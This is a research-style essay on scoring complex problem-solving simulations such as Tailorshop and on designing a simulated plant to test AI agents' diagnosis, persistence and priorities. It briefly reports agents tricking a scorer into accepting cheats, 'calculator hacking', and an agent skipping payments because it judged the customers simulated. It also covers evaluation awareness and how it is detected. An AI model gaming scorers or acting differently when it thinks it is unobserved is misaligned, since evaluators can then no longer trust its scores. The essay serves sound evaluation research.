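Greiff and Martin think knowledge distorts the measurement. Funke and colleagues reply that using knowledge well is part of solving real problems, so a test without it leaves out something important. Which view is right depends on the purpose of the test. An employer choosing a factory manager would want knowledge of factories to count, but a researcher studying how people learn an unfamiliar system would want to exclude it.

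### Calculating the best possible game

For decades nobody knew the best possible result in Tailorshop, so researchers could only rank players against each other. Sager and colleagues translated the original program into equations and, for each month in the records of 174 players, searched for the best final result the player could still reach. If that figure falls from 300,000 to 280,000 in a month, the month's decisions cost the player 20,000, even if the company's balance rose.

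On average, the best result still within reach was about 398,000 at the start and 221,000 with one month left. These figures are approximate because the search could stop at a plan that no small change would improve, even if a very different plan was better. The search also allowed fractions of machines and workers, and one restricted to whole numbers found only about 340,000 from the same starting point.

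Sager and colleagues also found a flaw in the simulation. Each additional delivery van increased demand, with no upper limit, so a player could in principle keep raising the score by buying more vans. They had to hold the number of vans at what each player had bought. A high score in the original game could therefore come from exploiting this flaw rather than from good management.

Engelhart, Funke and Sager, in *A Decomposition Approach for a New Test-Scenario in Complex Problem Solving*, then designed a new version, the IWR Tailorshop, with optimization in mind. One of its equations sets demand:

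next demand = 600 × e^(−0.02 × price) × ln(0.02 × advertising + 1) × (reputation + 0.5)

With a price of 50, advertising of 1,000 and a reputation of 0.79, demand is about 867 shirts. Doubling the advertising raises demand only to about 1,057, so no single purchase can increase it as easily as the vans did.

Even this version was too hard to solve exactly for periods longer than two months. Engelhart and colleagues therefore split off two smaller problems, finding the cheapest way to achieve a given shirt quality and the cheapest way to run a given number of sites. They solved these in advance for many values and replaced them with formulas designed never to overstate the costs. The simplified factory should therefore always do at least as well as the full one, so its best result is an upper bound on what any player can achieve. Over ten months, this bound was 291,146 and the best plan they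 found for the full factory reached 279,119, so the true optimum lies between the two.

Suppose a player starts with 175,000, as in their calculations, and finishes with 260,000. The final balance is between 89% and 93% of the best possible balance, but the player began with most of that money. The player's gain is between 73% and 82% of the largest possible gain, which is a fairer description of the result.

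An optimum can also be an unfair standard for players. In the original Tailorshop, the calculated plans bought most of the raw material for the second half of the year in month 6, when it was cheap. The calculation used the later prices, which a player in month 6 couldn't know. Falling short of the optimum is therefore not always a mistake, and a stricter comparison would use the best plan possible with the player's information.

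### What a test should record

A test should measure knowledge of a system separately from control of it. MultiFlux, the simulated machine that Zech and colleagues used, does this. Players first explore the machine and draw their own diagram of it. They then see the correct diagram and have to choose settings that bring four displays to zero. They don't see the results of their choices, so they can't use one answer to improve the next. Players who draw a poor diagram but do well with the correct one have trouble finding causes, while those who do badly even with the correct diagram have trouble using it to choose settings.

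A test of general ability also needs several different systems. Süß and Kretzschmar report correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between scores in three large microworlds. If the typical correlation is 0.3, the reliability of an average over k microworlds, as a measure of what they have in common, is

0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

It takes about ten microworlds to measure the ability to manage complex systems with a reliability of 0.8. Averaging two runs of Tailorshop also gives a reliability of 0.8, but only as a measure of skill at Tailorshop.

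Greiff and colleagues consider even repeated runs of Tailorshop impractical, because each takes an hour or more and people learn from one run to the next. An AI agent can play ten simulations at once and start each without any memory of the others. But its final balances would not be comparable, because the same balance may be good in one simulation and poor in another. To average them meaningfully, researchers would first have to convert each into a share of the possible gain, which requires an optimum, or at least an upper bound, for every simulation.

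## How could these tests become evaluations of AI agents?

A microworld can test for all three mistakes if its designers know the true cause of the trouble, let a quick fix work for a while, and record the diagnosis before the agent acts. The length and scoring of the game also matter, because a short game can give a higher score to a manager who neglects the cause than to one who addresses it. It is still unclear how well the results would predict an agent's conduct in a real organization.

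### A plant that wears out

An imaginary plant shows how the length of a test can reverse its result. The plant has 40 staff hours a week and starts with 50 worn parts, and 10 more parts wear out every week. Each worn part causes 0.2 breakdowns a week, and each breakdown takes an hour to repair. An hour of prevention removes half a worn part. Any hours left over count as output.

In the first week, 50 worn parts cause 10 breakdowns, so a manager who only repairs has 30 hours left for output. A week later, there are 60 worn parts and 12 breakdowns, which leaves 28 hours. The time left keeps falling by two hours a week, so output stops in week 16.

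A second manager spends 30 hours a week on prevention, which removes 15 worn parts a week, five more than wear adds. The manager has no hours for output in the first week, one in the second and nine in the tenth. After ten weeks no worn parts remain, and 20 hours of prevention a week are enough to keep up with new wear, leaving 20 hours for output.

| Week | Output, repair only | Total | Output, with prevention | Total |
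|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 22 | 130 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 210 | 9 | 45 |
| 15 | 2 | 240 | 20 | 145 |
| 19 | 0 | 240 | 20 | 225 |
| 20 | 0 | 240 | 20 | 245 |
| 30 | 0 | 240 | 20 | 445 |

After ten weeks the first manager leads by 210 to 45, and the second doesn't take the lead until week 20. A ten-week test would therefore give the higher score to the policy that ruins the plant.

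If the agent knows that the game lasts ten weeks and that only output counts, choosing repairs over prevention is not a mistake. An hour of prevention saves a tenth of an hour of repairs in each later week, so even an hour spent in the first week saves only 0.9 hours by the end of the game.

A longer game has a similar problem near the end. Suppose a third manager does 30 hours of prevention for ten weeks and then stops. Output jumps to 40 hours in week 11, then falls by two a week. The total after 20 weeks is 355. This manager beats both others by running the plant down just before the game ends. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly finished CEO-Bench with plenty of cash and no customers.

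One remedy is to charge for the damage left behind. It takes two hours to remove a worn part, so the final score could subtract two hours for each one that remains:

| Policy over 20 weeks | Output | Worn parts left | Score after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 240 | 250 | −260 |
| Prevention for ten weeks, then none | 355 | 100 | 155 |
| Prevention throughout | 245 | 0 | 245 |

With the same charge, prevention scores higher even in a ten-week game, 45 to −90. The agent has to know about the charge in advance, because otherwise it would lose points for pursuing the goal in its instructions.

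### From a plant to a test

So far the managers have known what causes the breakdowns. To test diagnosis, the designers must hide the cause and make several causes look alike at first. Worn parts, a bad batch of material and machines set to run too fast could each produce ten breakdowns in the first week. The simulator picks one of these causes at random for each game. Because the designers know which one it picked, they can calculate which checks would expose it, much as Gogleva and colleagues did with their gene networks. They can then discard any plant in which no check would expose the cause.

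Invented names for the parts and products stop an agent from looking up the answer, but they may matter less than the underlying structure. Gogleva and colleagues ran 320 sessions in which they gave the genes either invented names or those of real human genes, such as TP53. The choice of names made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or DeepSeek V3.1. This is expected, because the program wires its networks at random, so knowing about a real gene doesn't help. The sessions tested only prediction in healthy organisms, so they don't show whether familiar names affect diagnosis.

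The plant has a well-known structure, and new names wouldn't disguise it. An agent trained on management textbooks may recommend prevention as soon as it reads about a factory with breakdowns. Prevention should therefore be the wrong choice in many of the games, so that an agent that always chooses it would fail them. If the machines break down because they run too fast, 30 hours of prevention a week achieves nothing. If the cause is a bad batch of material that will run out in three weeks, the best policy is to repair the machines and wait.

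The quick fix has to work at first, or the agent has no reason to be satisfied with it. It also has to fail later, unlike LUCA's compensating repairs. In the plant, repairs restore the machines every week while the number of worn parts keeps growing.

Gathering information should also use up a resource the agent needs. An inspection could take three staff hours that would otherwise go to production. The designers can vary the number of hours so that inspecting is worthwhile in some games and wasteful in others. An agent that always inspects would then do no better than one that never does.

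Finally, the agent has to state its diagnosis before it acts. Each week, the harness could require a probability for each cause and a forecast of next week's breakdowns before it accepts the agent's orders. A single final diagnosis, as in LUCA, wouldn't work because the plant needs orders every week. Having to state a diagnosis may make the agent think harder than it normally would, so some games should run without this step to see whether the agent's actions change.

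### Three proposed measures

The plant lets researchers define one measure for each mistake. These three measures are proposals, and researchers would have to check them against agents whose mistakes they already understood.

| Mistake | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Premature closure | The probability that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would give the agent's chosen cause at the moment the agent commits to it |
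| Symptom-chasing | The share of games in which the agent ends the trouble, minus the share in which it names the cause, reported with how often the trouble returns |
| Persistence against evidence | The number of decisions the agent takes between decisive contrary evidence and a change of policy |

#### Probability at commitment

An ideal reasoner here is a program that is given all the possible causes and updates their probabilities correctly. Suppose the three causes start out equally likely, and breakdowns rise from 10 to 12 in the second week. Wear always produces this rise, while under each of the other two causes it happens by chance a quarter of the time. The probability of wear is then 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 67%. An agent that commits to wear at this point scores 0.67, and one that commits to a bad batch scores 0.17.

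The agent can do better by inspecting the machines first. Suppose an inspection reports heavy wear 90% of the time when wear is the cause and 10% of the time when it isn't. After a report of heavy wear, the probability that wear is the cause is 0.67 × 0.9 / (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1), or about 95%.

An agent can score low without making a mistake, because the next check may cost more than a wrong guess. Evaluators should penalize it only when it commits to an explanation without first making a worthwhile check. An agent that blames wear in every factory will also score well by luck whenever the evidence points to wear, so evaluators must average scores across factories whose problems have different causes.

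The ideal reasoner may also have information the agent lacks. Gogleva and colleagues judged experiments by each network's true wiring, and by that standard 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of random choices. An agent could choose sensibly given what it knows and still score poorly by that measure. A fairer ideal reasoner would start with the same instructions as the agent and treat every plant the simulator can produce as possible.

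Some agents avoid committing to an answer. In one of Xiao and Yu's experiments, where documents supported two rival answers, GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 3%. If only firm answers count, GLM-5's score would be based on the small and unusual share of runs in which it chose. Asking for probabilities reduces this problem. Evaluators can also check the agent's orders, because an agent that claims to be undecided but spends all its spare hours on prevention has in practice chosen a cause.

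#### Rescue, diagnosis and relapse

The designers could measure rescue in the plant by setting a target of 20 hours of output a week. A manager who only repairs meets the target for six weeks and misses it from week 7 on. A manager who does 30 hours of prevention misses it for ten weeks and meets it after that. If the designers checked only in week 6, they would count the first manager's policy as a rescue and the second's as a failure, and checking only in week 12 would reverse both results. The test therefore has to run long enough for both rescues and relapses to happen, and it has to report both.

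An agent can also have a small gap between rescue and diagnosis because it is bad at both. On LUCA's medium organisms, GPT-4o had the smallest gap of the seven models because it rarely succeeded at either. Ranking agents by the gap alone would put GPT-4o ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which was much better at both.

Subtracting one rate from the other also hides what happened in each game. If an agent rescues half the plants and correctly diagnoses only the other half, the difference is zero even though every rescue followed a wrong diagnosis. Counting the games that end with both a rescue and a wrong diagnosis is safer.

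#### Decisions after contrary evidence

Suppose the agent blames breakdowns on a bad batch of material that runs out at the end of week 3. If the agent is right, breakdowns should drop in week 4. Instead there are 16 that week and 18 the next. The designers might call the evidence decisive once the ideal reasoner assigns less than a 5% chance to the bad batch being the cause. If that happens before the agent's decision in week 5, and the agent changes its policy in week 9, it has made four decisions against the evidence.

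Designers can easily start the count at the wrong point. If the agent never opened the breakdown figures, the count measures neglect of information. Designers should therefore record when the evidence became available and when the agent opened it, as Xiao and Yu did with their documents. They also have to allow for delay, because a correct policy can look like a failure until it takes effect. If the game ends before the agent changes course, the number of decisions counted is a minimum.

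The measure also misses agents that adopt an explanation after the evidence has ruled it out. In one LUCA session that Gogleva and colleagues describe, an agent tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result favored the true fault over G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent named G008 as the cause, and its rescue still worked. The agent may not have been treating G008 as the cause when it got the contrary results, and if so, it had no policy to abandon. The first measure would catch this mistake, because G008 was an improbable cause when the agent committed to it.

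An agent that changes its policy every week would get a perfect score on a test that only penalizes persistence, so the test should also count changes that follow uninformative results. Gogleva and colleagues assigned models a hypothesis and showed them a result that couldn't distinguish it from its rival. The models switched hypotheses in 5 to 13 of 43 cases, depending on the model.

Designers could save time by writing the failed policy into the agent's history. Xiao and Yu did this with dead-end searches, but Claude Fable 5's safety layer blocked the made-up histories, so they have no sunk-cost result for that model. Having the agent run the plant from the first week gives it a real history, but designers then can't ensure that every agent starts with the same mistake.

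### Can't, or doesn't?

An agent that never inspects its machines may be unable to interpret the results of an inspection, or it may be able to interpret them but not bother to inspect. Better training in diagnosis might help in the first case, while a reminder might be enough in the second.

One way to tell them apart is to test the agent on each part of the job separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) did this with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error of about 10%, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate.

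The researchers first asked each model only to measure a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The height of this builder's towers estimates what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully in the full task. They compared this with the model's actual towers:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skill − random result)

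Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, and two models both build towers that average 16 cm. The first model measures blocks well when that is its only task, and could build towers that average 17 cm if it fully used this skill. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. The second measures blocks badly even when that is its only task, and could average only 16 cm with full use of its skill. Its score is (16 − 15) / (16 − 15), or 1, because it did as well as it could.

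All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation didn't explain the drop. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what it was capable of.

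These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the scores. The method depends on the model understanding how the parts fit together, because a model that can measure and stack but doesn't see why measuring matters has a planning problem. Everitt and colleagues report that the models nearly always understood this, although some tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones.

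In one subtask for the plant, the agent would receive the inspection reports and have to identify the cause. In another, it would learn the cause and have to write a staffing plan. If an agent passes both but only repairs machines in the full game, it can probably interpret a report and plan prevention. It may still be unable to do everything at once, so a third test could include a weekly reminder to consider an inspection. If the reminder is enough, the agent had the ability but wasn't using it.

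Everitt and colleagues also used a tower that collapsed partway through, and treated rebuilding it as a sign of goal-directedness. The plant's third measure might count the same behavior as a mistake. Whether the agent should try again depends on what it can learn from the collapse about its chances of success, so a test of persistence needs some games in which the agent should keep going.

### When no answer is correct

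Some differences between agents reflect their priorities. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring these differences with "litmus tests", which show how an agent resolves a trade-off that has no right answer. A separate reliability score indicates whether the agent is competent enough for its choice to be meaningful.

In one litmus test, an agent assigned workers to tasks for 30 rounds. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raised the company's revenue, while sharing tasks evenly equalized pay. The agent had to balance both goals, but its instructions didn't specify how much weight to give each. Its score ranges from 0, full priority for equal pay, to 1, full priority for revenue.

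| Model | Score when balancing both goals | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.92 |

The reliability scores come from further games in which the agent had to pursue only one goal. When Claude only had to equalize pay, its score fell to 0.01, so its 0.16 was apparently a deliberate compromise. GPT-4o scored 0.02 with that instruction, not significantly different from its 0.07. Gemini was less reliable at pursuing a single goal, so its 0.33 may partly reflect poor control. All three models are now old.

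The designers could run a similar test with the plant by asking an agent for the most output this month in one game, the best possible condition of the machines in a second, and a balance of the two in a third. If the agent can do each of the first two, its behavior in the third shows its priorities.

An agent's priorities can't explain every failure to invest in prevention. In another litmus test, Fish and colleagues had models choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best explained their choices. The rate ranged from 7.0% for GPT-4o to 11.9% for Claude. In the plant, an hour of prevention returns a tenth of an hour every week, so even an agent with Claude's rate should spend time on prevention if the plant will keep running for years. An agent that refuses has either misunderstood the plant or expects the game to end soon.

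### What to compare an agent with

A raw score means little without some idea of what other players would get. Four comparisons are useful, and each answers a different question.

Comparing an agent with a random player shows how much of the agent's score requires no skill. In LUCA's prediction tasks, usually only one of three traits changes noticeably, so a program that runs no experiments and predicts 0.5 for everything gets about two-thirds of the answers right. Gogleva and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy was about the same, between 63% and 67%, in networks of 40 or more genes.

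A fixed rule's score shows whether the game requires adjusting to new evidence. A rule can also do worse than chance. In networks of 20 genes, a program built on the assumption that gene effects simply add up got 55% right, while the random one got 65%. As in CEO-Bench, the result depends on how the researchers choose the rule, so they should choose it on one set of plants and test it on another.

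An ideal reasoner, limited to what an agent could find out, shows how much was achievable.

The agents should also be compared with people, who need the same instructions, information and number of games. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a platform that reconstructs published experiments from start to finish and runs AI agents through them. Its first version contains 12 studies and uses only human effects that independent evidence supports. The same precaution would matter for tests of persistence, because later experiments often failed to reproduce Staw's result on escalation.

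### How many games, and in which harness?

A single game is weak evidence, as the beer game showed. GPT-5 mini's costs there had a standard deviation of 45% of the average. If results in these tests vary as much, the average of three games will typically be off by 45% / √3, or 26%, and the average of 30 games by 8%.

Estimating a rate takes even more games. If an agent names the right cause about half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points after 20 games and 10 points after 100. A good test needs to repeat the same plant to show how consistent the agent is, and also use new plants to show whether it can handle different causes.

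Randomness in the simulator can also make agents harder to compare. Chen and colleagues gave each part of CEO-Bench its own stream of random numbers, so with the same seed, market research uncovers new customer groups in the same order whatever the agent does elsewhere. In the plant, the same method would keep an extra inspection from changing the random draws behind later breakdowns, so two agents would face the same bad luck in the same weeks.

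CEO-Bench showed that a test measures the harness as well as the model. Fish and colleagues kept their prompts and software simple so that they could compare models fairly, and they expect real businesses to use more specialized ones. A company choosing an agent should test it in the harness the company plans to use. A researcher who wants to attribute a mistake to the model should test the model in several harnesses, including one that always shows the full history, so that an agent missing part of the record isn't mistaken for a stubborn one.

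### When the agent knows it is a test

An agent may behave differently if it realizes that the plant is simulated. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", according to a slide from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026). A score from that simulation would be poor evidence of how the agent treats real customers.

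Recognition could also make an agent look better than it is. An agent that takes the plant for a puzzle may expect a hidden cause and search harder for it than it would in real work. The test would then underestimate how often the agent settles on a cause too early.

Researchers can check an agent's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, uses AI judges to find reasoning that steps outside the fiction, such as calling the situation a test, mentioning a grader or asking whether the colleagues are real. The judges also separate remarks about what the evaluators want from remarks about mechanics, such as when the simulation will read the results. This method can't detect an agent that recognizes the test but doesn't write that down.

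Agents may also become more likely to recognize a test as a long game goes on. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters answered a series of prompts in one conversation and remarked more and more often on being tested. The character designed to be wary of exploitation did so most. The evidence is weak because each prompt ran only once per character, but the paper sensibly suggests measuring recognition separately for each configuration of an agent. In the plant, recognition might peak late in the game, when the designers are counting decisions made against the evidence.

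An agent can also raise its score by attacking the simulator. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked for days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. Evaluators should therefore keep the plant's hidden cause and the scoring program on a computer the agent can't reach.

Unintentional errors in the simulator can be just as damaging. According to a note added to the *LUCA* paper in November 2026, later fixes affect some of its results and comparisons. Before testing any agent, designers could have a program search for policies with implausibly high scores, which would expose flaws like the unlimited delivery vans in Tailorshop.

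Simulated people add another source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that agents' success rates in a customer-service test varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customers. Compared with real customers, the simulated ones made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The plant avoids this problem as long as equations determine everything that happens in it.

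### Do the results predict conduct in deployment?

The best evidence that tests can predict how an AI system will later behave comes from ordinary conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI has started to use before releasing a model. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often it misbehaves, use that rate as a forecast, and compare it with what happens after release.

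The method correctly predicted whether misbehavior would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds whose frequency changed by at least half. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted the direction correctly for seven of the 13. With this method, the models showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as they did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

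The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a form of cheating they call calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. Overall, the method did not significantly beat simply assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If small differences in tools can cause a 21-fold error in forecasting behavior in single replies, an invented plant is unlikely to predict how often an agent will make mistakes in a real plant.

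A test may rank agents correctly even if the rates it measures are wrong. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared five AI interviewers on three topics, first with simulated people and then with real ones. The two sets of results correlated at 0.74 or more on 10 of the 12 measures. However, simulated interviews closely resemble real ones because both consist of questions and answers.

Physical systems can differ from their simulations in more ways. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated tasks in real smart homes and checked the outcomes with independent instruments. Task completion, the system's report, the visible effect and the final state could all differ within one run. A risk profile based on earlier measured trials still predicted the failures better than a simpler baseline in all 11 test sessions. *SimVerity* can therefore approve an agent, withhold judgment or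 call for further checks. A plant test could have the same three outcomes, with a good simulation score leading to a supervised trial before anyone gives the agent a real maintenance budget.

OpenAI's method could also help to test whether results from the simulated plant carry over to real management. Researchers could give an agent a factory's maintenance records up to a certain week, ask for its diagnosis and next decision, and compare the diagnosis with what engineers later found. If the results carry over, agents that commit too early in the simulated plant should also do so with the real records. This would be a weaker check on persistence, because the records show the consequences of the managers' decisions, not the agent's.
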